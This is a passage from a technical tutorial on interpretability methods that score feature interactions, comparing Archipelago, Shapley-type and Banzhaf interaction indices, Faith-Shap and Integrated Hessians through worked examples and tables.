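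The analyst chooses how many pairs to keep. Tsang and colleagues kept three for sentences and five for images, and offered a slider for trying other values. In one film review, "predictable" was negative by itself but joined a positive group with "jumps" and "style" when they kept more pairs. If too many pairs are kept, all the features merge into one group and the explanation is useless. A reviewer for NeurIPS, the conference that published the paper, objected that it gave no principled way to choose the number, even though most pairs in a real network will have scores above zero.

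### Strength and contribution

In the last step, Archipelago gives each group $I$ a separate attribution score, which is the effect of the group with everything else removed:

$$\phi(I)=v(I)-v(\emptyset)$$

Tsang and colleagues introduced this second score because they distinguish the strength of an interaction from its contribution to the prediction. Their example is "a bad, terrible, awful, horrible movie". Any one of the four adjectives makes the review negative, so a second one adds little, and the mixed difference for "bad" and "awful" is positive. In a chart where positive values mean favourable sentiment, the pair would look like praise. The attribution score is negative, as a reader would expect. Similarly, "dull" and "boring" in the first section have a mixed difference of +2, although together they contribute −4.

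The argument is sound for charts of this kind, but the attribution score does not measure interaction. Both models in the first section's table output −2 for "not good", so $\phi$ is −2 for both. Only the detection score differs between them, at 16 for the model with negation and 0 for the other.

The attribution scores of all groups add up to $v(N)-v(\emptyset)$ if no interaction crosses between groups. If "not" and "good" are in separate groups in the model with negation, their scores are −1 and +3, which add up to +2, although the output is −2. With a limit of three or five pairs, some interactions usually remain outside the groups, so the sum is rarely exact.

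A simple check for this uses a complementary score, $v(N)-v(N\setminus I)$, which measures how much the output changes when the group is removed from the full input. In the appendix to their preprint, Tsang and colleagues show that this score also adds up correctly under the same condition. If no interaction crosses the group's boundary, both scores are equal. For "good" on its own they are +3 and −1, and the gap of 4 comes from its interaction with "not". Computing both scores takes one extra run per group. A large gap means that the group interacts with something outside it, but equal scores don't rule this out, because several interactions can cancel.

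### Archipelago's results

Tsang and colleagues first tested the detection score on four artificial functions with 40 inputs and known interactions. All methods ranked the interacting pairs almost perfectly on one function, which was made of products. The other three functions contained rules such as "output 1 if inputs 1 to 20 are all present". Archipelago ranked every interacting pair above every non-interacting one on these three, while the competing methods that could run scored between 0.50 and 0.78, where 0.5 is chance.

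These functions suit Archipelago well. A pair in the 20-input rule shows an interaction only if the other 18 inputs are present. The full context always includes them, but a random context that keeps each input with probability one half includes all 18 only once in 262,144 draws on average. The test shows that the two extreme contexts can reveal interactions that random sampling misses, but it includes no function with interactions that random sampling would reveal and the extreme contexts would miss.

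They also tested the attribution score on real models, a BERT sentiment classifier and an image classifier called ResNet152. For text, they compared the scores of phrases with sentiment ratings by people. For images, they checked whether regions showing the predicted object received higher scores than other regions. The results are for the highest and lowest 10% of each method's scores:

| Method | Phrases (correlation with ratings) | Image regions (0.5 is chance) |
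|---|---|---|
| Archipelago's attribution score | 0.836 | 0.919 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.737 | 0.786 |
| Removing the group from the full input | 0.639 | 0.705 |
| Shapley-Taylor index | 0.286 | 0.626 |
| Shapley interaction index | −0.018 | 0.530 |

The last two methods average mixed differences over contexts. Their low values mostly confirm the distinction between strength and contribution, since a mixed difference is not meant to match a phrase's sentiment. These methods were also run only on pairs, because larger groups would have taken too long. Another reviewer pointed out that a model may reach its prediction for reasons people would not give, in which case a faithful explanation would disagree with the human ratings. The table therefore shows which scores look sensible to people, but it is weak evidence of which best describe the model.

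Researchers still use Archipelago as a baseline. *H-Sets* (2026), a method for finding interacting regions in images, ran it with the number of groups fixed at five. Others have tried it on question answering, which a later section covers.

### What happens between the two extremes

A score that uses both contexts can still miss an interaction. A NeurIPS reviewer suggested a function that outputs 1 only if exactly five of ten inputs are present. At most two inputs are present in any run in the empty context, and at least eight are present in the full context, so the output is always 0 and Archipelago's score is 0. Yet the mixed difference for a pair is +1 when three or five of the other eight inputs are present and −2 when four are, which makes it nonzero in 182 of the 256 possible contexts.

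Tsang and colleagues exclude such cases by assuming that a mixture of more than three real and replaced inputs has no special joint effect, because a placeholder such as "_" carries no meaning. Several reviewers doubted this assumption. A model whose output jumps once half of its input is masked, like some of those in the previous section, would violate it. The reviewer's function contributes nothing to the prediction being explained, since the output is 0 with all inputs present and with all of them removed, but the missed interaction matters to someone who wants to know what the model would do if a few inputs changed.

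To test whether two contexts are enough, Tsang and colleagues added random contexts one at a time and compared the lists of the five or ten strongest pairs before and after each addition. The lists from the full context alone and from both contexts had little in common, which is good evidence against relying on one context. After a third context, the lists changed much less. Part of this stability is automatic, because each new context has a smaller weight in the average.

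*The Interaction Bottleneck of Deep Neural Networks* (Deng, Ren and colleagues, 2025) gives some support to the choice of extremes. The study averaged mixed differences separately for each number of other inputs present. In image, text and 3D-shape models, the averages were large when few or nearly all of the other inputs were present, and small in between. But positive and negative values can cancel within an average, so a small average is compatible with large interactions in many contexts. There are also far more contexts in the middle. With 20 inputs, a pair has one context with none of the others present and 48,620 with nine of them present.

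## Averaging a pair's effect over contexts

With 20 inputs, every pair has 262,144 contexts, and the scores in the previous section use only one or two of them. The alternative is to average the mixed difference over all contexts, and researchers have argued for several sets of weights. The best-known of the resulting indices are the Shapley interaction index, the Banzhaf interaction index, the Shapley-Taylor index and Faith-Shap. They can give different scores for the same model, output and baseline. The reason is easiest to see once the output is split into Möbius coefficients.

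### Möbius coefficients

Written as a formula, the Möbius coefficient from the previous section is, for a set $S$ of inputs,

$$a(S)=\sum_{T\subseteq S}(-1)^{|S|-|T|}\,v(T)$$

The coefficient of a single input is its effect on its own, and the coefficient of a pair is, as before, the mixed difference in the empty context. For three inputs, the coefficient is the mixed difference of two of them with the third present, minus the same difference with the third absent. Fujimoto and colleagues point out that the result is the same whichever input is treated as the third. Adding up the coefficients of all subsets of $S$ gives the output $v(S)$, so the $2^n$ coefficients contain the same information as the $2^n$ outputs.

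Take a model with three inputs and the value function

$$v=x_1+2x_1x_2+3x_1x_2x_3$$

where $x_i$ is 1 if input $i$ is in place and 0 otherwise. The Möbius coefficients are the numbers in the formula: 1 for input 1, 2 for the pair (1,2), 3 for all three inputs together, and 0 for every other set. Input 2 does nothing without input 1, and input 3 does nothing unless both of the others are present.

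The output is 1 with only input 1 in place, 3 with inputs 1 and 2, 1 with inputs 1 and 3, and 6 with all three. It is 0 in the other four cases. Each pair has two contexts:

| Pair | Mixed difference, third input absent | Mixed difference, third input present |
|---|---|---|
| (1,2) | 3 − 1 − 0 + 0 = 2 | 6 − 1 − 0 + 0 = 5 |
| (1,3) | 1 − 1 − 0 + 0 = 0 | 6 − 3 − 0 + 0 = 3 |
| (2,3) | 0 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 0 | 6 − 3 − 1 + 1 = 3 |

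In every row, the third input raises the mixed difference by 3, the three-way coefficient. Each index turns a row into one number.

### Four sets of weights

The **Shapley interaction index**, for which Grabisch and Roubens supplied the axioms, is

$$I^{\mathrm{Sh}}_{ij}=\sum_{T\subseteq N\setminus\{i,j\}}\frac{|T|!\,(n-|T|-2)!}{(n-1)!}\,\Delta_{ij}v(T)$$

The weights come from a random order, as they do for the Shapley value. We treat $i$ and $j$ as a single item, shuffle it with the other inputs, and take the mixed difference with the inputs that come before the pair as the context. Every context size is then equally likely. In the example, the third input comes before the pair half the time, so the score of (1,2) is ½ · 2 + ½ · 5 = 3.5. The other two pairs get 1.5 each.

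The **Banzhaf interaction index** gives every context the same weight:

$$I^{\mathrm{Bz}}_{ij}=\frac{1}{2^{n-2}}\sum_{T\subseteq N\setminus\{i,j\}}\Delta_{ij}v(T)$$

This amounts to tossing a coin for each of the other inputs to decide whether it stays. With only one other input, the weights are again ½ and ½, so the scores are still 3.5, 1.5 and 1.5.

The **Shapley-Taylor index** of Dhamdhere and colleagues also uses a random order, but without gluing. The context consists of the inputs that come before both $i$ and $j$:

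$$I^{\mathrm{ST}}_{ij}=\frac{2}{n}\sum_{T\subseteq N\setminus\{i,j\}}\binom{n-1}{|T|}^{-1}\Delta_{ij}v(T)$$

Input 3 comes before both 1 and 2 in a third of all orders, so the pair (1,2) gets ⅔ · 2 + ⅓ · 5 = 3, and the other pairs get 1 each. The index also scores each input by its effect on its own, giving 1, 0 and 0.

**Faith-Shap** starts from a different idea. Tsai, Yeh and Ravikumar (2022), in *Faith-Shap*, look for single scores $e_i$ and pair scores $e_{ij}$ whose sum over any set of inputs comes as close as possible to the model's output for that set. They minimise

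$$\sum_{S}\mu(S)\Bigl(v(S)-v(\emptyset)-\sum_{i\in S}e_i-\sum_{\{i,j\}\subseteq S}e_{ij}\Bigr)^2,\qquad \mu(S)\propto\frac{n-1}{\binom{n}{|S|}\,|S|\,(n-|S|)}$$

and require an exact match when all inputs are in place. With single scores only, the same regression yields the ordinary Shapley values. With pairs included, the best pair scores turn out to be another weighted average of mixed differences:

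$$e_{ij}=6\sum_{T\subseteq N\setminus\{i,j\}}\frac{(|T|+1)!\,(n-|T|-1)!}{(n+1)!}\,\Delta_{ij}v(T)$$

For three inputs, these weights are also ½ and ½, so the pair scores are 3.5, 1.5 and 1.5. The single scores are the Möbius coefficients minus a correction for larger sets:

$$e_i=a(\{i\})-\sum_{T\ni i,\ |T|\ge3}\frac{2(|T|-2)}{|T|\,(|T|+1)}\,a(T)$$

The correction here is $\tfrac{2}{12}\cdot3=0.5$ for each input, which leaves 0.5, −0.5 and −0.5.

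The next table lists all the scores. For the Shapley and Banzhaf interaction indices, the single-feature scores are the ordinary Shapley and Banzhaf values, which the same formulas give when applied to a single feature.

| Scores | 1 | 2 | 3 | (1,2) | (1,3) | (2,3) | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Möbius coefficients up to pairs | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Shapley | 3 | 2 | 1 | 3.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 12.5 |
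| Banzhaf | 2.75 | 1.75 | 0.75 | 3.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 11.75 |
| Shapley-Taylor | 1 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 6 |
| Faith-Shap | 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | 3.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 6 |

Only Shapley-Taylor and Faith-Shap add up to the output of 6. The Shapley values already add up to 6, so adding the pair scores counts part of the output twice. The Möbius coefficients fall short by 3 because the table leaves out the three-way coefficient.

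### A fourth input

The Shapley and Banzhaf scores differ once there are more than three inputs. Add a fourth input and the term $12x_1x_2x_3x_4$, so that the full output is 18. Now suppose that each input outside the pair (1,2) stays in place with probability $p$, independently of the others. The expected mixed difference is

$$2+3p+12p^2$$

because the three-way term counts only if input 3 is present, and the four-way term only if both 3 and 4 are. As Grabisch and Roubens showed in more general terms, the Banzhaf index is this expression at $p=\tfrac12$, and the Shapley interaction index is its average over all $p$ from 0 to 1. For the term $3p$, both come to 1.5. But the average of $p^2$ is ⅓, while the square of ½ is ¼, so the four-way term contributes 4 to the Shapley score and only 3 to the Banzhaf score. The totals are 7.5 and 6.5.

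Shapley-Taylor and Faith-Shap also average over $p$, but not uniformly. Shapley-Taylor weights each $p$ by $2(1-p)$, which gives more weight to sparse contexts, and its score is 5. Faith-Shap uses $6p(1-p)$, which gives more weight to values near $1/2$, and its score is 7.1. The two single-context scores from the previous section each correspond to one value of $p$. The empty context is $p=0$ and gives 2, and the full context is $p=1$ and gives 17.

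With longer inputs, the weights differ much more. For a pair among 20 inputs, this is the share of the total weight that falls on contexts of three sizes:

| Other inputs in place | Shapley | Banzhaf | Shapley-Taylor | Faith-Shap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.3% | 0.0004% | 10.0% | 1.4% |
| 9 of 18 | 5.3% | 18.5% | 5.3% | 7.5% |
| All 18 | 5.3% | 0.0004% | 0.5% | 1.4% |

The Banzhaf score puts three quarters of its weight on contexts with 7 to 11 of the other inputs present. Deng and colleagues found that average mixed differences are small in that range, so Banzhaf scores for long inputs may be low even for pairs that interact strongly when the text is nearly complete. Some models also change their behaviour abruptly on these half-masked texts. Shapley-Taylor, by contrast, puts 19 times as much weight on the empty context as on the full one, so it relies heavily on texts with hardly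 any words.

### How larger effects end up in pair scores

All four indices have the same form when written in Möbius coefficients. The score of a pair is its own coefficient plus a share of the coefficient of every larger set that contains it. *Exact Computation of Any-Order Shapley Interactions for Graph Neural Networks* (2025) describes the Shapley-based indices as differing essentially in how they distribute these higher-order terms. For a set of $t$ inputs, each pair inside it receives the following share:

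| Size of the set | Shapley | Banzhaf | Shapley-Taylor | Faith-Shap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| 4 | 1/3 | 1/4 | 1/6 | 3/10 |
| 20 | 1/19 | 1/262,144 | 1/190 | 1/70 |
| $t$ | $\frac{1}{t-1}$ | $\frac{1}{2^{t-2}}$ | $\frac{2}{t(t-1)}$ | $\frac{6}{t(t+1)}$ |
| $t$, all pairs together | $\frac{t}{2}$ | $\frac{t(t-1)}{2^{t-1}}$ | 1 | $\frac{3(t-1)}{t+1}$ |

A pair can therefore have a high score without any two-way effect. In the three-input game, inputs 2 and 3 have a Möbius coefficient of 0, and together, without input 1, they leave the output at 0. Their score is still 1.5 or 1, all of it from the three-way term. If that term were 300 instead of 3, the score would be 150 or 100. An analyst who sees this score and tests inputs 2 and 3 without input 1 will find no interaction.

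A score of zero is just as ambiguous, because a pair's own coefficient and its shares of the coefficients for larger groups can cancel. The earlier model that needs at least two of three words has a coefficient of +1 for each pair and −2 for all three words. The Shapley, Banzhaf and Faith-Shap scores are 1 − 2/2 = 0 for every pair, while Shapley-Taylor gives 1 − 2/3 = 1/3. Dhamdhere and colleagues show that the Shapley interaction index is zero for every pair in majority functions of any size above two. With the cutoff at $m$ inputs, the mixed difference is +1 when $m-2$ others are present and −1 when $m-1$ are, and these cancel because the index weights both sizes equally.

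Neither problem arises if every set of three or more inputs has a Möbius coefficient of zero. All four indices then equal the pair's Möbius coefficient.

### The axioms behind each index

All four indices keep three of the Shapley value's properties from the first section: linearity (scores add up when models do), symmetry (interchangeable inputs get equal scores) and the dummy axiom (for pairs, an input that adds the same amount in every context has a score of zero with every other input). Grabisch and Roubens proved that an index with these properties must be a weighted sum of mixed differences, with weights that depend only on the size of the context. The mixed differences come mainly from the dummy axiom, because an input with a constant effect can score zero only if the outputs with and without it enter the sum with opposite signs.

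These requirements leave the weights open, and each index needs something more:

| Index | Further requirements |
|---|---|
| Shapley interaction | Recursive axiom; single scores are Shapley values |
| Banzhaf interaction | Recursive axiom; single scores are Banzhaf values |
| Shapley-Taylor | Scores add up to the change in output; interaction distribution |
| Faith-Shap | Scores add up to the change in output; best fit to the model |

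The recursive axiom defines the pair score of $i$ and $j$ as the single score of $i$ when $j$ is always present, minus the single score of $i$ when $j$ is always absent. In the three-input game, if input 2 is always present, input 1 has a Shapley value of 4.5, the average of the 3 it adds before input 3 is added and the 6 it adds afterwards. If input 2 is always absent, input 1 has a value of 1. The difference is 3.5, as before.

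Fujimoto, Kojadinovic and Marichal considered the recursive axiom technical and "tailor-made", and found a replacement. If the members of a group have no effect unless all of them are present, the group behaves like one input. Their axiom requires the interaction among the members to equal the value of that merged input. Given linearity, symmetry and a slightly stronger dummy axiom, it is equivalent to the recursive axiom.

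When two inputs are merged into one, the Banzhaf value of the new input is the sum of the two old values, which is not generally true of the Shapley value. In the example, inputs 1 and 2 have Banzhaf values of 2.75 and 1.75, and the merged input has 4.5. Their Shapley values of 3 and 2 add up to 5, but the merged input again has 4.5. The Banzhaf interaction index extends this additive property to pairs, which is convenient for text, where a word may be split into several tokens. In the earlier example, "not" and "terrible" had a mixed difference of +4. When "terrible" is split into the tokens "terr" and "ible", "not" has a Banzhaf score of +2 with each, which adds up to +4. Shapley-Taylor gives 4/3 with each, which adds up to 8/3. The Shapley interaction index also gives +2 with each token here, but its scores do not add up this way in general. In the four-input game, input 1 scores 5.5 with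 input 3 and 4 with input 4, a total of 9.5, but it scores 7.5 with the two merged.

Dhamdhere and colleagues introduced the interaction distribution axiom, which keeps the joint effect of three or more features out of the scores of single features. If the scores must also sum to the total effect, all of the joint effect must go to the pairs, and by symmetry they share it equally. A three-way effect of 3 therefore adds 1 to each of the three pairs.

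Tsai and colleagues consider the recursive and interaction distribution axioms less natural than the original Shapley axioms, and present Faith-Shap as a way to do without them. But requiring the best fit is also an extra condition that needs its own justification.

### Should the scores add up?

Dhamdhere and colleagues argue for additivity (game theorists call it efficiency) because it prevents inflated interactions. If the model is the product of all $n$ inputs, its output rises by 1 in total, but the Shapley interaction scores of all pairs add up to $n/2$. With 20 inputs, the pairs seem to account for ten times the actual change. Simple rescaling can't remove this inflation because it depends on the size of the interacting sets, which the analyst usually doesn't know.

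The argument holds for anyone who wants to read pair scores as portions of a prediction. But additivity alone does not restrict the pair scores. For any set of pair scores, one can subtract half of each from the Shapley value of each of its two inputs and use the results as single scores. The total is always right, because each pair score is added once and subtracted in two halves. *From Shapley Values to Generalized Additive Models and back* (2022) develops a version of this idea, the n-Shapley values, for interactions of any order. At order two, they keep the Shapley interaction scores for pairs and adjust the single scores so that everything adds up.

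In the three-input game, the adjustment turns the Shapley values 3, 2 and 1 into 0.5, −0.5 and −0.5, which are also Faith-Shap's single scores. Dhamdhere and colleagues had already objected that such adjusted scores can have the wrong sign. Their example is $x_1+x_2+x_3+c\,x_1x_2x_3$, where every input adds 1 on its own. The adjusted single scores are $1-c/6$ (the paper prints $1-c/3$, but then the single and pair scores would not sum to the full output). They are negative when $c$ exceeds 6, even though no input lowers the output. Faith-Shap gives the same $1-c/6$, so the objection applies to it too.

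Baniecki, Biecek and Fumagalli (2026), in *The Metagame of Interpretability and Meta-Attributions*, prove that the Shapley-based indices all divide up the same Shapley values: an input's Shapley value is its single score plus half of each pair score that involves it. For input 1 this is 1 + 3/2 + 1/2 = 3 with Shapley-Taylor, and 0.5 + 3.5/2 + 1.5/2 = 3 with Faith-Shap. The real disagreement is about what a single score should mean. With Shapley-Taylor it is the effect of an input on its own. With Faith-Shap it is a coefficient in a fitted formula, which makes sense only together with the pair scores. (The same halving is also the starting point for directed versions, covered in a later section.)

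### Should the scores fit the model?

The argument for Faith-Shap is that a set of scores should also predict what the model does when inputs are missing. The next table compares the output of the three-input game with the sum of the scores of all inputs and pairs in place:

| Inputs in place | Output | Shapley-Taylor | Faith-Shap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | −0.5 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | −0.5 |
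| 1 and 2 | 3 | 4 | 3.5 |
| 1 and 3 | 1 | 2 | 1.5 |
| 2 and 3 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| All | 6 | 6 | 6 |

Shapley-Taylor is exact for single inputs and off by 1 for every pair. Faith-Shap is off by 0.5 in all six intermediate cases, so its sum of squared errors is 1.5, compared with 3 for Shapley-Taylor. No set of single and pair scores can be exact for every row, because the model contains a three-way effect. The single and pair Möbius coefficients alone would be exact for every row except the last, the prediction the analyst set out to explain, where they sum to 3 instead of 6.

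*Approximations of Lovasz extensions and their induced interaction index* (2007) notes that the Banzhaf interaction index also follows from an approximation problem, not only from axioms. If all subsets count equally and the fit need not be exact anywhere, the best pair coefficients are the Banzhaf interaction scores. The single-feature scores and constant from the same fit are not the Banzhaf values, though. Tsai and colleagues call the complete set Faith-Banzhaf. In the example, its single-feature scores are 0.25, −0.75 and −0.75, its constant is 0.375, and all eight fitted outputs are off by 0.375. The fitted value for the full input is 5.625, so the explanation slightly misses the actual prediction, but it has the smallest total error.

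To show what is at stake, Tsai and colleagues describe a task for up to 11 people. One person alone achieves nothing. A larger group earns 1 unit per member, minus a penalty $p$ for every pair of members, because people sometimes fail to cooperate. Intuitively, each person should score about 1 and each pair about $-p$. With $p=0.1$, the indices give:

| Index | Each person | Each pair |
|---|---|---|
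| Faith-Shap | 0.95 | −0.091 |
| Shapley-Taylor | 0 | 0.1 |
| Shapley interaction | 0.5 | 0 |
| Banzhaf interaction | 0.51 | −0.113 |
| Faith-Banzhaf | 1.08 | −0.113 |

The mixed difference is +1.9 when nobody else is present, because two people can do the task and one cannot. It is −1.1 when exactly one other person is present and −0.1 when at least two are. Shapley-Taylor puts 18% of its weight on the empty context, so the +1.9 makes a harmful pairing look helpful. Faith-Shap puts less than 5% there. With $p=0.2$, the group of 11 earns nothing in total and every Shapley-Taylor score is 0, although groups of 2 to 10 all earn something.

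The example is fair but limited, because its only irregularity is in very small groups, to which Shapley-Taylor gives the most weight. Someone who wants to know what one person achieves alone would consider 0 the right answer and Faith-Shap's 0.95 a mistake. Tsai and colleagues' second example, about a family that runs wind turbines, has the same design, with an exception for a single member and a smooth formula for larger groups.

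On real text, both additive indices find word pairs that make sense. Dhamdhere and colleagues ran Shapley-Taylor on a convolutional sentiment network and found that "both" strengthened "inspiring". They first used integrated gradients to select a few influential words per sentence, which can discard words that matter only in combination. Tsai and colleagues applied Faith-Shap to a BERT classifier of film reviews. "Never" and "forgot" had negative scores individually, but their pair score was +0.818 in "never forgot this movie". In a negative review, "appalling" and "waste" had a pair score of +0.357, which fits the pattern of "dull" and "boring" in the first section. These examples show that the scores can be sensible, but they don't show which index describes the model better.

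### When each index suits

Shapley-Taylor is the natural choice for explaining a single prediction when every part of the change from baseline to output should be counted once. Its single-feature scores are easy to interpret, and Baniecki and colleagues note that it keeps individual effects separate and projects all larger effects onto pairs. Its drawback is that it relies on nearly empty inputs. This is less of a problem for a table, where a sensible column average can fill in each missing value, than for a sentence with only one or two words left.

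Faith-Shap is better if the scores will be used in place of the model, for instance to predict which words someone could delete without changing the classification. Its scores for single inputs should then always appear with the pair scores, because a score of −0.5 for an input that never lowers the output will mislead anyone who sees only that score.

The Shapley interaction index works well for ranking pairs when the scores don't need to add up. It treats all context sizes alike, and it can be read directly as the change in one input's Shapley value when the other input is always present instead of always absent. Heidari and Rabusseau use it for the nodes of molecular graphs. If the scores do need to add up, the n-Shapley adjustment supplies scores for single inputs without changing the ranking of pairs.

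Banzhaf scores are useful when the analyst may regroup the inputs later, as when tokens become words, and when half-masked inputs are realistic, as in a table where many entries are often missing. Long texts call for caution because the scores concentrate on half-masked contexts. *Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions* (Thies, Baniecki and colleagues, 2026) treats Shapley and Banzhaf scores as options within one formula and lets the user choose the weights. Whatever the weights, an exact calculation needs the output for every subset, so long inputs require sampling, which a later section covers.

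Once the outputs for all subsets are available, computing a second index requires no further model runs. In the three-input game, the Shapley and Shapley-Taylor scores of each pair differ by 0.5, which is the three-way effect of 3 times the difference between ½ and ⅓. Such a gap proves that larger sets contribute to the pair score. Equal scores are weaker evidence that they don't, since the effects of larger sets can cancel if they have opposite signs.

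## Scores from second derivatives

The indices in the previous section switch inputs fully on or off. A neural network also accepts values in between, and software can compute its derivatives, so derivatives offer another way to find interactions. The first derivative $\partial f/\partial x_i$ is the effect of a small change in $x_i$, per unit of change. Its derivative with respect to $x_j$ is the rate at which that effect changes as $x_j$ changes. This mixed second derivative is the mixed difference for two tiny changes, divided by the product of their sizes. If the two inputs act independently, it is zero everywhere.

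An exact formula connects it to the mixed difference for large changes. With all other inputs fixed and a baseline $x'$,

$$f(x_i,x_j)-f(x_i,x_j')-f(x_i',x_j)+f(x_i',x_j')=\int_{x_i'}^{x_i}\!\int_{x_j'}^{x_j}\frac{\partial^2 f(s,t)}{\partial x_i\,\partial x_j}\,dt\,ds$$

The right-hand side adds up the second derivative over the whole rectangle between baseline and input. For the "not good" function $3x_1-x_2-4x_1x_2$, the derivative is −4 everywhere and the rectangle has area 1, so both sides are −4. In most networks the derivative varies across the rectangle, so its value at the input alone can be a poor measure of the interaction. In the "exclusive or" network of Janizek and colleagues, the output is flat around all four possible inputs, so every second derivative is zero there even though the two switches interact strongly.

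### Networks made of straight pieces

Many networks use the function $\mathrm{ReLU}(x)=\max(0,x)$ in their hidden units. Such a network is piecewise linear, so its input space splits into regions, and within each region the output is a weighted sum of the inputs plus a constant. All second derivatives are therefore zero inside every region and undefined on the boundaries.

The earlier example $\max(0,x_1+x_2-1)$ has a mixed difference of 1 at (1, 1) with a zero baseline, but its second derivative is zero on both sides of the line $x_1+x_2=1$. The whole interaction comes from the fold along that line, where the slope jumps from 0 to 1. A computer that evaluates derivatives at individual points will almost never land on the fold.

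Janizek and colleagues replace ReLU with a smooth curve after training, without retraining the network:

$$\mathrm{SoftPlus}_\beta(x)=\tfrac1\beta\log\bigl(1+e^{\beta x}\bigr)$$

The paper prints the exponent as $-\beta x$, which gives the mirror image of softplus. Softplus and ReLU differ most at zero, by $\log 2/\beta$, or about 0.07 for $\beta=10$. Softplus replaces ReLU's kink at zero with a narrow curved region in which the second derivative reaches $\beta/4$.

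A larger $\beta$ keeps the smoothed network closer to the original but narrows the band, so the calculation needs more points to sample it. For a network with one layer and $d$ inputs, Janizek and colleagues prove that on the order of $d\beta^2/\varepsilon$ points are enough for an error of $\varepsilon$. A smaller $\beta$ needs fewer points but explains a function less like the original network. They also cite an earlier proof that the replacement barely changes a network's outputs and first-order attributions. That proof doesn't guarantee the same for second derivatives, which the replacement is designed to change from zero to nonzero values. Repeating the calculation with a second value of $\beta$ is a sensible check. Networks with smooth units, such as the sigmoid or the GELU, need no replacement.

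### Integrated gradients, applied twice

Integrated Hessians, the method of Janizek and colleagues, takes its name from the Hessian, the matrix of all second derivatives. It rests on the observation that an integrated-gradients score is itself a function of the input. Call the score of input $i$ $\phi_i(x)$. Integrated gradients can then explain $\phi_i$ in the same way as it explains $f$, by giving every input $j$ a share of it:

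$$\Gamma_{ij}(x)=(x_j-x_j')\int_0^1\frac{\partial\phi_i\bigl(x'+\beta(x-x')\bigr)}{\partial x_j}\,d\beta$$

(Here $\beta$ is a position on the path and has nothing to do with SoftPlus.) For $j\neq i$, differentiating the formula for $\phi_i$ gives

$$\frac{\partial\phi_i(x)}{\partial x_j}=(x_i-x_i')\int_0^1\alpha\,\frac{\partial^2 f\bigl(x'+\alpha(x-x')\bigr)}{\partial x_i\,\partial x_j}\,d\alpha$$

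The factor $\alpha$ comes from the chain rule. At the point $x'+\beta(x-x')$, the distance $x_i-x_i'$ shrinks by a factor of $\beta$, so the off-diagonal entries are

$$\Gamma_{ij}(x)=(x_i-x_i')(x_j-x_j')\int_0^1\!\int_0^1\alpha\beta\,\frac{\partial^2 f\bigl(x'+\alpha\beta(x-x')\bigr)}{\partial x_i\,\partial x_j}\,d\alpha\,d\beta$$

On the diagonal, $x_i$ also appears in the factor in front of the integral, which adds a first-order term:

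$$\Gamma_{ii}(x)=(x_i-x_i')\int_0^1\!\int_0^1\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha\,d\beta+(x_i-x_i')^2\int_0^1\!\int_0^1\alpha\beta\,\frac{\partial^2 f}{\partial x_i^2}\,d\alpha\,d\beta$$

with both derivatives taken at $x'+\alpha\beta(x-x')$. Only the product $s=\alpha\beta$ matters for the position, so the off-diagonal double integral reduces to a single one with weight $s\log(1/s)$. This weight is zero at both ends of the path and peaks about 37% of the way from baseline to input. Unlike the rectangle formula, integrated Hessians therefore uses only the straight line between the two corners.

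The scores inherit several axioms from integrated gradients. The entries of the matrix add up to $f(x)-f(x')$, and each row adds up to the integrated-gradients score of its input. The matrix is symmetric. The scores for a weighted sum of two models are the same weighted sum of the models' scores. If two inputs are interchangeable and have equal values and baselines, they interact equally with every other input. The scores also depend only on the function the network computes, whereas Neural Interaction Detection can give different results for two networks that compute the same function with different weights.

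If no single baseline is natural, Janizek and colleagues average the scores over many baselines from the training data, which they call expected Hessians.

One study applied integrated Hessians to a model that predicts how a leukaemia patient's cancer cells respond to a pair of drugs, using 12,362 measured responses. The presence of the drug venetoclax was the most important feature, but its score varied widely between samples. Part of the variation came from the second drug. Venetoclax had a strong negative interaction with artemisinin, which separate experimental data confirmed. This interaction tended to be more negative in patients whose cells showed higher activity in a group of cancer genes.

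### Interactions that leak into single scores

Take $f=x_1+x_1x_2^2$ at the input (1, 3), with a baseline of (0, 0). The output is 1 + 9 = 10. The derivatives are

$$\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_1}=1+x_2^2,\qquad \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_2}=2x_1x_2,\qquad \frac{\partial^2 f}{\partial x_1\partial x_2}=2x_2,\qquad \frac{\partial^2 f}{\partial x_1^2}=0,\qquad \frac{\partial^2 f}{\partial x_2^2}=2x_1$$

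The integral of $\alpha^2\beta^2$ over both variables is 1/9, which gives

$$\Gamma_{12}=\Gamma_{21}=1\cdot3\cdot\frac{2\cdot3}{9}=2,\qquad \Gamma_{11}=1+\frac{9}{9}=2,\qquad \Gamma_{22}=3\cdot\frac{2\cdot3}{9}+9\cdot\frac{2}{9}=4$$

Janizek and colleagues interpret a diagonal entry as the main effect of an input, after subtracting its interactions with all others. Removing inputs leads to a different result:

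| Part of the output | Integrated Hessians | Effects found by removal |
|---|---|---|
| Input 1 on its own | 2 | 1 |
| Input 2 on its own | 4 | 0 |
| The pair (both entries together) | 4 | 9 |
| Total | 10 | 10 |

Input 2 has no effect when input 1 is at its baseline, yet it gets a main effect of 4. In total, 5 of the 9 units of interaction are wrongly assigned to the single-input scores.

Part of the interaction leaks into the diagonal entries because integrated gradients is applied twice. For a product of powers, integrated gradients divides the value in proportion to the exponents, so $x_2$ gets two thirds of $x_1x_2^2$ and $x_1$ gets one third. The score of $x_2$ is also a multiple of $x_1x_2^2$, so the second application assigns two thirds of that score to $x_2$ again. The diagonal entry for $x_2$ therefore contains 4/9 of the interaction and the one for $x_1$ contains 1/9, which leaves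 4/9 for the pair.

For a product $x_1^a x_2^b$, integrated Hessians assigns the pair only a fraction $2ab/(a+b)^2$ of the interaction, which is never more than half. For $x_1^{100}x_2$ the fraction is about 2%, and for the "not good" function the method assigns the pair only −2 of the −4. Because this fraction depends on the shape of the function, a stronger interaction can score below a weaker one. ReLU networks have the same problem. For a closely smoothed $\max(0,x_1+x_2-1)$ at (1, 1), the two off-diagonal entries add up to only about 0.35, while the mixed difference is 1.

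### Sum of Powers

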